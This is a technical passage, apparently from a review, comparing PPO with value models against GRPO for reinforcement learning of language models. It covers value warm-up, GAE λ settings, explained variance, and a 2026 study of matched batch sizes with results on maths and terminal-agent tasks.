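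The check ignores length, so the advantages must have caused the shortening. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by token position and found that they were higher for earlier tokens. They attribute this to copying the value model from a reward model, which is trained only on the last token of a complete response and tends to score unfinished text lower the more of it is missing. (Huang and colleagues saw similarly low scores for unfinished summaries.) The copy therefore predicts a low reward at the start of a response and a higher one towards the end. Its prediction rises at most steps, and GAE adds up these increases.

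High advantages for early tokens don't fully explain the shorter responses, because a bonus shared by every possible next token cancels out on average. But at λ = 0.95, the bonus depends on the token. Suppose the copy predicts −3 while a solution looks half done and −1 once the text starts to state an answer. If at least a hundred tokens remain, a token that starts the conclusion gets an advantage of about 2, whether or not the answer is right. A token that starts a check of earlier work gets about 0, because the predictions stay near −3 for the next few dozen tokens, so the policy learns to conclude early. This bias would disappear at λ = 1.

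The baseline's λ of 0.95 also slowed the correction of these errors, because it applied to the value model's targets too.

### Warm-up and explained variance

The repair takes four steps:

1. Freeze the policy and sample responses from it.
2. Train the value model to predict the full return from every position, which means setting λ to 1.
3. Continue until the value loss and the explained variance settle.
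4. Save the value model, load it and start PPO.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in rewards that the value model predicts:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

where R is the reward that a response went on to earn and V is the prediction. A constant prediction has an EV of 0. In the REINFORCE++ example with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, a value model that knew both success rates cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.09, which is an EV of 0.64. One that swapped the rates raised it to 0.73, an EV of −1.92. (Yuan and colleagues write that both metrics should reach "sufficiently low values", but a good value model has a high explained variance.)

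Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *EVPO* that, at λ = 1, subtracting the value model's predictions gives less noisy advantages than subtracting a single average when explained variance (EV) is positive, and noisier ones when it is negative. A positive EV computed across many prompts doesn't show that the value model beats a group mean, because a group mean also adjusts for the difficulty of each prompt.

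EV also misses two kinds of error. If every prediction is too low by 3, EV is the same as if they were all correct, which is one reason to watch the value loss as well. The measurements in VinePPO also suggest that a value model can get a high EV by predicting only which problems are hard.

During warm-up in VC-PPO, the value loss fell quickly and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the value model first learns the range of the rewards and then which tokens are better. After 100 steps of PPO, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 warm-up steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect overfitting beyond 100 warm-up steps, but with only one score for each length, the drop could also be chance.

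Pan and colleagues tested warm-up on two grid games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, with a 3-billion-parameter model. Training the value model alone for 200 steps made later learning faster and steadier. Ignoring the value model for the first few dozen steps and subtracting the batch mean instead had the same effect. The second method needs no extra training phase, so part of the benefit of warm-up may come from protecting the policy from the value model's bad predictions.

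The paper's own method, EVPO, checks EV throughout training and uses the value model only when EV is positive. It beat PPO and GRPO on all four tasks tested. On Sokoban, EVPO solved 60.4% of puzzles, compared with 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO. On maths, it reached 41.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO.

### Separate λ values for the policy and the value model

VC-PPO's other change is decoupled GAE, which uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ, normally 0.95, for the policy's advantages. Yuan and colleagues reason that noise harms policy updates more than it harms the value model, because fitting a value model is ordinary regression, which tolerates noisy targets well.

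The VC-PPO paper also argues that training the value model with a different λ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy gradient. Its derivation shows this only for the prediction subtracted at the current position, whose contribution to the gradient averages to zero. When the policy's λ is below 1, the advantage also includes the value model's predictions at later positions, and errors in those still bias the gradient. Decoupled GAE therefore works best with an accurate value model, which warm-up is meant to provide.

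The table shows AIME accuracy with responses limited to a context of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Value warm-up | λ for the value model | λ for the policy | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO baseline | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | – | – | – | 35.8 |

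In this comparison, PPO scores 6.1 points higher than GRPO when the policy's λ is 0.99, but 6.4 points lower when λ is 1, even after value warm-up.

This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's test and with Open-Reasoner-Zero, where λ = 1 clearly beat 0.95. The likely explanation is that their runs at 0.95 also trained the value model on poor targets, since neither team described a separate warm-up or separate λ values. After warm-up and training on full returns, the value model may be accurate enough that a slightly lower policy λ helps more by reducing noise than it hurts by adding bias. If so, λ = 1 is a safe setting for a PPO baseline but not necessarily the best one.

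The experiments don't fully separate the effects of warm-up and decoupled GAE. Yuan and colleagues say they removed each in turn, but they give no result for decoupled GAE without warm-up. The run they label as lacking decoupled GAE has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run with λ = 1 for both networks, so it is probably the same configuration. If so, they report no run with warm-up and λ = 0.95 for both networks.

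In their introduction, Yuan and colleagues claim a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher score comes from a run with a longer context limit of 16,000 tokens. In that setting, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO 38.9%, a difference of about three problems out of 30. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GRPO was slightly ahead, 49.4% to 48.8%.

In this comparison, PPO is the proposed method and GRPO is the baseline. Yuan and colleagues don't give GRPO's group size or describe a search over its settings, so here GRPO, rather than PPO, may be the untuned baseline.

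### VAPO's length-adaptive λ

In April 2025, a larger ByteDance team that included all five of VC-PPO's authors released a successor. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept the value warm-up and λ = 1 for the value model, but made the policy's λ depend on the length of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(α × length), with α = 0.05

For a 200-token response, α × length is 10, so λ is 0.9. At 400 tokens λ is the usual 0.95, and at 10,000 tokens it is 0.998.

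In VAPO, the weights that GAE puts on future TD errors add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is α × length, so the advantage depends mainly on roughly the next 5% of the response. In a 10,000-token response, the reward has a direct weight of at least 1% for the last 2,300 or so tokens, compared with about 90 tokens at a fixed λ of 0.95. For the first token, that weight is only about a billionth at any length, so VAPO still relies on the value model for most of the response.

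Yue and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B and made seven changes to plain PPO. They then removed each change in turn from the full method and scored each version by its average accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts.

| Run | AIME 2024 (%) | Points below VAPO | Does the change involve the value model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 | – | – |
| No value warm-up | 11 | 49 | Yes |
| No decoupled GAE | 33 | 27 | Yes |
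| No length-adaptive λ | 45 | 15 | Yes |
| No raised upper clipping limit | 46 | 14 | No |
| No token-level loss | 53 | 7 | No |
| No extra loss on correct answers | 54 | 6 | No |
| No group sampling | 55 | 5 | No |
| DAPO | 50 | 10 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B (GRPO) | 47 | 13 | – |
| Plain PPO | 5 | 55 | – |

The token-level loss gives every token in a batch the same weight, so long responses count for more. The extra loss trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers. Group sampling draws 16 responses for each of 512 prompts instead of one response for each of 8,192 prompts, so the total number of responses stays the same.

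Without value warm-up, VAPO loses nearly all of its gain over plain PPO. But the losses from removing each of its seven components separately add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain, so they aren't shares of that gain. In the runs without warm-up, the value model starts as a copy of the reward model. These runs show that the copy is a bad starting point when λ is below 1, but they don't show that PPO always needs a warm-up. Open-Reasoner-Zero avoided the collapse with a random output layer and λ = 1. Plain PPO's score of 5 therefore reflects a poor combination of settings.

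Part of VAPO's lead over DAPO comes from an added loss on correct answers, not from the value model. Without that loss, VAPO scores 54, which cuts the lead from 10 points to 4, little more than one AIME problem. VAPO also uses a raised clipping limit, a token-level loss and group sampling, but DAPO uses all three too, so they help explain the lead over plain PPO but not the lead over DAPO. Yue and colleagues repeated the full VAPO run three times and got peak scores of 60 to 61, but they don't report repeating the ablation runs.

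### T1: warm-up for agents in a terminal

*T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) used warm-up for a much larger model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active per token. The model carries out tasks in a Linux terminal, some of which take more than 300 tool calls. Each batch contains one rollout for each of 512 tasks, so there is no group mean to subtract, and PPO depends on its value model for the reference reward. *T1* sets both λ and γ to 1.

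The value model's learning rate is 0.000015, which is 15 times the policy's rate of 0.000001. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 30, perhaps because the notation table expresses both rates as multiples of 0.0000005, with 30 for the value model and 2 for the policy.

Unlike VC-PPO's warm-up, the team's trained the policy as well as the value model, for one pass over a set of terminal tasks called TMax-15k. The team then kept only the value model. In the main run, this value model's explained variance never went negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without warm-up, explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of 58 logged steps.

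At −33.6, the prediction errors have 34.6 times the variance of the rewards. The rewards in that run were 0 or 1, with a variance of at most 0.25, so the errors had a standard deviation of up to 2.9. A value model that far off makes the advantages extremely noisy. But the two runs differ in much more than warm-up:

| | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 if the task is solved, otherwise 0 | Number of checks passed, divided by 20 |
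| Training tasks | TMax-15k | T1-15k |
| Starting policy | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
| Routing replay | Apparently off | On |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, before and after | 43.8% to 47.2% | 49.4% to 64.0% |

Routing replay makes the training software use the same parts of the model for each token as the software that generated the token. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these differences when discussing the reward's effect, and the same caution applies to warm-up.

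The change in reward could raise explained variance by itself. The maximum reward is 0.2 for a task with four checks and 1 for a task with 20. The team gave harder tasks more checks, so a value model may be able to predict much of the reward from the task description. The description can't help in this way when every solved task earns 1, because the maximum is then the same for all tasks.

The warmed-up value model also appears to come from the run without warm-up, since Yang and colleagues describe that run's trained value model as its lasting contribution. If so, the two curves partly show the same network earlier and later in training. The result is still useful because it shows that a value model can be reused for new tasks and a new reward with only two batches for recalibration.

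Better value predictions didn't always improve the policy. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the value model's learning rate from 10 to 20 times that of the policy increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tasks and the reward were limiting the policy.

Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO on the T1-15k tasks with the same reward and hardware budget. It solved 51.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 after both 10 and 20 steps, while PPO reached 56.2% after 10, a difference of four tasks out of 89. PPO's largest later gains came at steps 70 and 110, long after the last GRPO evaluation, and the paper doesn't describe any tuning of GRPO. They make a stronger practical argument against GRPO, which is that a group is complete only when its slowest rollout finishes, and terminal tasks vary enormously in length.

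*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tests warm-up more cleanly, on an agent that decides when to use a search tool. Removing warm-up from its 7B model lowered exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA by about 9 points. The policy and value predictions share one network in this method, so early value errors also disturb the policy directly, and a separate value model might need warm-up less. The study's PPO baseline, based on Search-R1, received the same warm-up, which removes one common source of unfairness.

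### Evidence from dialogue

Before VC-PPO, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to initialize the value model when training a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chatbot: copying the reward model, copying the instruction-tuned model with a random output layer, and training the value model in advance until its loss was close to zero. The choice affected stability early in training but hardly changed the final results.

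Zheng and colleagues still recommended training the value model first, because it made the early updates steadier. They also noticed that a reward model is an imperfect starting point for a value model, since it scores whole responses and a value model has to score every step. Yuan and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues' paper for initializing the value model as a copy of the reward model, but the setup recommended in that paper trains the copy before PPO begins.

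The task probably explains why initialization mattered so little. Chat responses are usually much shorter than long maths solutions, so the final reward reaches more of the tokens directly. Zheng and colleagues also used a KL penalty and a policy learning rate of 0.0000005, half of VC-PPO's. These kept the policy changing slowly, which gave a poor value model time to improve before it did much harm. The result is consistent with the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, in which PPO succeeded on short summaries with a value model copied from the reward model and no warm-up.

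The lack of value warm-up is therefore a weaker objection to the PPO baselines for ReMax and RLOO, which were trained on short responses, than to a baseline trained on long reasoning. However, the evidence from dialogue consists mainly of training curves, so a difference in final quality could have gone unnoticed.

### What warm-up costs

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calculates the arithmetic required for an 8-billion-parameter policy with a value model of the same size. PPO needs 1.8 times as much as GRPO, and VC-PPO needs 2.1 times as much as GRPO. A 200-step warm-up makes up 14% of VC-PPO's total. The formula leaves out the generation of the warm-up responses, and including it would raise the share to about 18%. A team can reuse the saved value model in later runs with the same starting policy and reward, so a search over PPO's other settings needs only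 one warm-up.

By the same count, VAPO's speed advantage over DAPO mostly disappears. Yue and colleagues report that VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60% as many steps. If each step takes 1.8 times as much arithmetic, VAPO's total arithmetic is 1.08 times DAPO's, not counting the value model's warm-up.

Shan and colleagues also ran VC-PPO and GRPO with three random seeds each. Across six maths benchmarks, VC-PPO averaged 50.9% and GRPO 50.0%. All three VC-PPO runs beat all three GRPO runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the methods were equally good. The 0.9-point gain is small given that VC-PPO takes twice the arithmetic. But their VC-PPO runs may have been poorly configured, because their settings list only λ = 1, apparently for the policy as well, and using λ = 1 for the policy lowered VC-PPO's score by 12 points in the original ablation.

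Shan and colleagues argue that an ordinary value model is limited because it must score a partial solution in a single pass. In their tests, enlarging it from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters hardly reduced its error. They propose GenAC, whose value model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. The value model learns this format from examples written by GPT-5, then trains on the outcomes of a frozen policy before PPO starts. GenAC scored 51.9% in its one reported run and used 4.5 times as much arithmetic as GRPO.

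Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary design in *S3AC* but improved its warm-up. A single starting policy produces few long, correct solutions, so they trained the value model on responses from policies of different strengths. They also gave the new output layer small initial weights and raised the limit on gradient size from 1 to 10. With the limit at 1, large gradients from the output layer had shrunk the updates to the rest of the network.

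They used VAPO's formula for λ but raised α from 0.05 to 1.5. The first token of a long response then gets about half its signal directly from the reward, so the policy depends much less on the value model's later predictions.

With a 397-billion-parameter model, S3AC averaged 87.3% on five benchmarks, against 85.1% for an improved version of GRPO. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the scores were 80.5% and 76.4%, but S3AC also used its value model to choose prompts. The difference was largest when each prompt had only one response, so no group mean was available, and the 35B model reached 80.9% with S3AC and 70.4% with REINFORCE++.

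## PPO and GRPO at matched batch sizes: a 2026 study of 1,200 runs

Most of the comparisons so far used a single batch size, so they can't show whether the ranking would change at another. For example, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) reports that its method, which has a value model, beat GRPO on AIME 2025 by 97.3% to 93.5%, but both were trained on batches of 128 rollouts. A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy but doesn't change its bias. Since a value model is meant to reduce noise, and a bad one adds bias, PPO should do best against GRPO when batches are small.

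Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO at matched batch sizes from 4 to 65,536 rollouts per policy update. PPO generally led at small batch sizes, and GRPO usually matched or overtook it at larger ones. In some of the longer control tasks, PPO still led at the largest batch size tested.

### One policy objective for both methods

The study covers control tasks, maths problems and tasks in a Linux terminal. All but 96 of its more than 1,200 runs use tiny networks on control tasks.

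| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Two layers of 64 units | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Rollout length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | Up to 4,096 tokens | Up to 65,536 tokens |
| Rollouts per update | 4–65,536 | 4–4,096 | 128–2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Rollouts per prompt, GRPO | 4–16 | 2–16 | 16 |
| Rollouts per prompt, PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
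| Value learning rate | 0.005 | 0.0000025 | 0.000005 |
| Value warm-up | None | 200 updates | 250 updates |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

PPO's λ followed VAPO's length-based formula, in which a parameter α controls how much the advantages rely on the value model. In a long rollout, the final reward has a direct weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first token's advantage, which is 0.005% for α = 0.1, 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5. The terminal runs did not use α = 0.1. The value model always trained on full returns.

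Both methods used the same policy objective, which ignores any token whose probability ratio falls outside the range from 0.5 to 5. Unlike PPO's clipping, it doesn't correct such a token when the token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. "PPO" in this study therefore means a value model with GAE, and the study didn't test clipping. In the control tasks, this masking had no effect because the policy took only one step per batch.

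The choice of objective may matter for language models. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve. The reward collapsed under PPO's clipping, even with λ = 1, but stayed stable when they instead limited the absolute change in each token's probability. A run with PPO's clipping might therefore have done worse than the PPO runs here.

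Unusually, PPO may have received more tuning than GRPO in this study. Wei and colleagues tried two learning rates for the value models that were language models, and one or two passes over each batch. They took the policy's learning rate from earlier projects. They describe no search over GRPO's settings apart from a check on its group size.

### Alignment and noise scale

The study explains its results in terms of gradient direction. Common optimizers such as AdamW are largely unaffected by a gradient's overall length, so the accuracy of its direction matters most.

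Let g be the true policy gradient, which is the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The gradient estimated from a single rollout is random, with some mean μ. Two numbers describe how good the estimate is:

- Alignment c is the cosine of the angle between μ and g. It is 1 if the estimates point the right way on average.
- Noise scale ν is the variance of a single rollout's gradient, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of μ.

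*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) introduced the noise scale and defined it for unbiased gradients. The paper found that the noise scale roughly predicts the largest useful batch size on tasks as different as image recognition and the video game Dota 2.

Averaging over B independent rollouts keeps the mean at μ and divides the variance by B. The expected squared length of the batch gradient is therefore |μ|²(1 + ν/B). Its component in the direction of g is c|μ| on average. Dividing this component by the typical length gives

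expected cosine similarity ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

This is an approximation, because the average of a ratio isn't exactly the ratio of the averages. It works well when the length of the batch gradient varies little from batch to batch.

When B equals ν, the expected cosine is 71% of c. It approaches c as the batch grows but never exceeds it. In PPO, an inaccurate value model at low λ lowers c, and more rollouts won't raise it. If GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, its average gradient is the true gradient multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. That factor shortens the gradient but doesn't change its direction, so c is exactly 1. Dividing by the standard deviation can lower c somewhat.

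### The crossover batch size

Suppose GRPO has the better alignment and PPO the lower noise scale. The batch size at which the two are equally good follows from setting their squared cosines equal:

c_G² / (1 + ν_G/B) = c_P² / (1 + ν_P/B)

where G stands for GRPO and P for PPO. Multiplying out gives c_G²(B + ν_P) = c_P²(B + ν_G), and solving for B gives

B* = (c_P²ν_G − c_G²ν_P) / (c_G² − c_P²)

In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.6 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000. The crossover is then at (0.36 × 1,000 − 0.81 × 100) / (0.81 − 0.36) = 279 / 0.45 = 620 rollouts.

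| Rollouts per update | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 620 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Researchers who compared PPO and GRPO only at a batch size of 64 rollouts would conclude that PPO was much better, while those who used only 4,096 would conclude that GRPO was, even if both groups ran their experiments correctly.

Raising λ makes PPO rely less on the value model, which changes the batch size at which GRPO catches up. If a higher λ gives PPO c = 0.8 and ν = 300, GRPO catches up at about 2,300 rollouts. If PPO's alignment equals GRPO's, the curves never cross, and the two methods become equally good as the batch grows.

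The noise scale also tends to rise with the length of the task. When the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the simple REINFORCE gradient is at most C × H, where H is the number of actions and C bounds how strongly a single action affects the gradient. Each action contributes a random term, and these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If both methods' noise scales double, so does the crossover. But the variance bound is only an upper limit and doesn't cover PPO's bootstrapped advantages, so it doesn't determine where a particular crossover will fall.

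Wei and colleagues checked the model on the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six controls, the formula's median error was only 0.003. PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, but its noise scale was also lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, GRPO had better alignment and no more noise, so the formula predicts no advantage for PPO there at any batch size.

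GRPO's noise scale in HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. In Pendulum, which has a single control, it rose from 13 to 533. The rise in Pendulum is harder to interpret because the policies measured at different lengths were trained with different batch sizes.

### Outcomes by task

A method leads at a given batch size if its average score is more than two standard errors higher than the other's. In the table, "GRPO from 256" means GRPO led at 256 rollouts and at every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means PPO no longer led from 256 rollouts onwards and the two methods tied at the largest size. "PPO" means PPO still led at the largest size.

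| Task | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO |
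| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO | PPO |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agents | – | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

The results mostly fit the model. GRPO overtook the heavily bootstrapped PPO (α = 0.1) in six of the seven settings that included it, but overtook the other two PPO versions only in the shorter control tasks.

PPO's lasting lead in HalfCheetah doesn't seem to come from bootstrapping. On a scale from 0 to 1, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. The value model was therefore useful mainly as a source of reference rewards.

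PPO's lead in HalfCheetah is weak evidence about long reasoning. The score in these control tasks is the sum of the rewards for each action. The policy receives this score only at the end of a rollout, but the value model is given the sum so far, which halfway through can already be about half the final score. GRPO can't use this information because it compares only final scores. A half-finished maths solution has no such running total, so PPO wouldn't have this advantage on text.

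### Scores in mathematics and terminal tasks

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained on 10,000 problems and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks, including GSM8K and 500 problems from MATH. They trained the terminal agents on about 14,000 tasks from TMax-15K, which the T1 team also used, and averaged scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the smaller TB-Lite. Before reinforcement learning, the averages were 20.0 for mathematics and 18.0 for terminal tasks.

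| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
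| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, PPO with α = 0.5 leads GRPO by 2.7 points at 4 rollouts and by 0.8 at 256, and the two are tied from 1,024 onward. The heavily bootstrapped version of PPO ends 1.2 points behind GRPO. A comparison at 4,096 rollouts could therefore show GRPO beating PPO or not, depending only on α.

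Small groups probably account for some of GRPO's trouble with small batches. At 4 rollouts per update, GRPO sampled two responses to each of two problems. If the policy solves each problem half the time, both responses to a problem get the same reward half the time, so every advantage is zero in a quarter of updates. A method that subtracts a running average of rewards could still learn from these updates, but none of the language-model runs used such a method.

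Group size seems to matter less at larger batch sizes. *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, splits GRPO's noise into differences between prompts and differences between responses to the same prompt. With 1,024 rollouts, GRPO covers only 64 problems, while PPO covers 1,024. Even so, Wei and colleagues found that groups of 16 brought GRPO's gradient within 0.02 of the best cosine similarity they measured in mathematics.

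Some of the ties are less certain than they look. With three seeds per method, a gap of more than two standard errors would appear by chance about 12% of the time. On the held-out problems used to choose checkpoints, PPO with α = 1.5 scored 57.5% at 4,096 rollouts and GRPO scored 56.8%, which would count as a PPO lead under the study's rule.

The terminal results are weaker evidence because each score comes from a single training run, and the standard errors cover only repeated evaluations of the finished policy. The two PPO versions also change rank between 128 and 512 rollouts, and at 512 the version with the higher benchmark average scored 4.3 points lower on held-out training tasks. Differences between training runs may be large. PPO's consistent leads of 2.9 to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes are harder to dismiss.

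The evidence that GRPO catches up at a larger batch size in terminal tasks than in mathematics is weaker. Wei and colleagues increased the batch size by a factor of four at each step. For α = 0.5, PPO lost its lead somewhere between 256 and 1,024 rollouts in mathematics and between 512 and 2,048 in terminal tasks. These ranges overlap, so GRPO could catch up at the same batch size in both.

### Value models that see the answer

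The value models in these runs had more information than the policy. In mathematics they received the reference answer and a worked solution, and in terminal tasks they received the grading tests and the target state. This is possible because the value model is not used after training.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) explain in *Le Critique* that, at λ = 1, such privileged information leaves the gradient unbiased if it doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to sample, given the text so far. A reference answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the response began. The response's final reward doesn't meet it because the reward depends on the sampled token. A value model that saw this reward could predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

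Privileged information made little difference to the maths results. Wei and colleagues repeated the α = 1.5 runs with an ordinary value model at five batch sizes. At the last token, the privileged value model explained 97% of the variance in rewards and the ordinary one 53%, but near the start of a response the two performed about equally well. The benchmark averages of the resulting policies differed by at most 0.3 points. Privileged information may matter more at lower α, where PPO relies more on the value model, and in terminal tasks, but the study includes no such runs.

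A privileged value model made more difference in the experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model with λ = 1 and batches of 64 or 128 rollouts. It outperformed an ordinary value model every time on logic puzzles, program prediction and Sudoku. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the privileged model saw the solved grid. An ordinary value model has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a move is right.

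The Sudoku result is also an exception to the rule that value models outperform group means at small batch sizes. With 64 rollouts per update, the ordinary value model did worse than a group mean. It had trained for only 20 steps before the policy started to learn. A poor value model can therefore eliminate PPO's lead over GRPO at small batch sizes, and the value models in the 1,200-run study may have been better than those in a typical PPO baseline.

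Showing the value model the answer can also hurt accuracy. When Qi and colleagues did so on their set of 1,460 problems, the reward rose faster, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then fell. On about 40,000 problems, the same change improved both. They also got better results by limiting the value model's predictions to the possible range of rewards and by not rescaling the advantages in each batch to unit variance. Wei and colleagues did rescale the advantages and mention no limit on the predictions, so their PPO could probably have done better.

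### Batch size, amount of data and learning rate

Within each task, every run made the same number of policy updates, so PPO and GRPO trained on equal numbers of rollouts at any given batch size. But larger batches meant more training data. A maths run with 4,096 rollouts per update used 3.3 million rollouts, while one with 4 per update used 3,200. GRPO may therefore catch up at large batch sizes partly because it has more data, and it might also catch up at a small batch size if it trained for longer.

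In the largest runs, both methods may also have learned all they could from the 10,000 problems, in which case they would tie regardless of which had the better gradient. These runs used about 330 responses per problem, and GRPO's benchmark average didn't improve between 1,024 and 4,096 rollouts per update. To separate these effects, one could train GRPO with 64 rollouts per update for 12,800 updates, which would use as many responses as the run with 1,024.

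Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* that researchers should compare batch sizes at equal numbers of samples and adjust the learning rate for each batch size. When they raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, their GRPO runs learned about equally well per response from 512 to 8,192 responses per update, and their PPO runs did so from 256 to 2,048. When they doubled GRPO's batch size without changing the learning rate, GRPO needed 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy.

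The 1,200-run study used a learning rate of one millionth for the language models at every batch size. Li and colleagues used the same rate with 1,024 responses per update. If it suits that size, then by the square-root rule it would be 16 times too high at 4 rollouts and half the right value at 4,096. A rate that is too high makes a noisy gradient more harmful, which could exaggerate PPO's lead at small sizes. But a lower rate would also slow learning within a fixed number of updates. Nobody has tested the rule at such small batches, so it is unclear whether retuning would shrink the gap.

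### Compute

A value model is worth using only if its benefits justify the compute needed to train it. Wei and colleagues estimated the time each run needs on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, counting generation, training and copying the updated policy to the machines that generate text. On terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 rollouts per update scored 33.8 with an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 rollouts and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9.

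These figures exclude value warm-up, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal agents. Including it raises PPO's total to 141 GPU-hours, or 41% of GRPO's instead of 27%. All the terminal PPO runs shared one warm-up, though, so each run's share of that time is smaller.

The warm-up also gave PPO 16,000 extra terminal rollouts, compared with 25,600 in the whole of the smallest run that followed. Giving GRPO the same total would raise its batch from 128 to 208 rollouts. That wouldn't close the gap, since GRPO with 512 rollouts still scored slightly below PPO with 128.

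At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18% to 29% less compute, and without a value model to warm up or λ to choose. In mathematics, its run with 1,024 rollouts had the highest average of all and used less compute than any run with 4,096. These results favor GRPO for teams that can run batches of this size. They are also stronger evidence than most of the papers that introduced critic-free methods could offer, because the PPO runs in this study were well configured.

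The balance between PPO and GRPO also depends on the resources each rollout uses. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on terminal tasks, and the estimates leave out the computers that run the terminals. When rollouts use a lot of resources, as with search agents that pay per query, the method that needs fewer rollouts has an advantage.

### GRPO in classical control

A year earlier, *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free methods on five control tasks, with ten seeds each. PPO clearly won on all of them except CartPole, a short pole-balancing task. The paper drew a simpler conclusion than the 2026 study, that a value model remains necessary for long tasks.

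De Oliveira and colleagues ran their PPO baseline with the defaults of CleanRL, a library of simple reference implementations: λ = 0.95, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2. These suited the tasks fairly well, since the rewards came at every step. On CartPole, PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse, and they acknowledge that more tuning might have prevented this.

The comparison put GRPO at a disadvantage. It used only eight parallel simulations, and the larger study found that PPO usually outperforms GRPO with batches that small. The eight rollouts in a group also began from different starting states, so some of the differences between them came from the luck of where each one started.

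GRPO also had fewer batches to learn from. PPO could update after 128 steps in each simulation, but GRPO needed complete episodes, which last 1,000 steps in HalfCheetah. With a budget of one million steps in that environment, PPO collected about 980 batches and GRPO collected 125.

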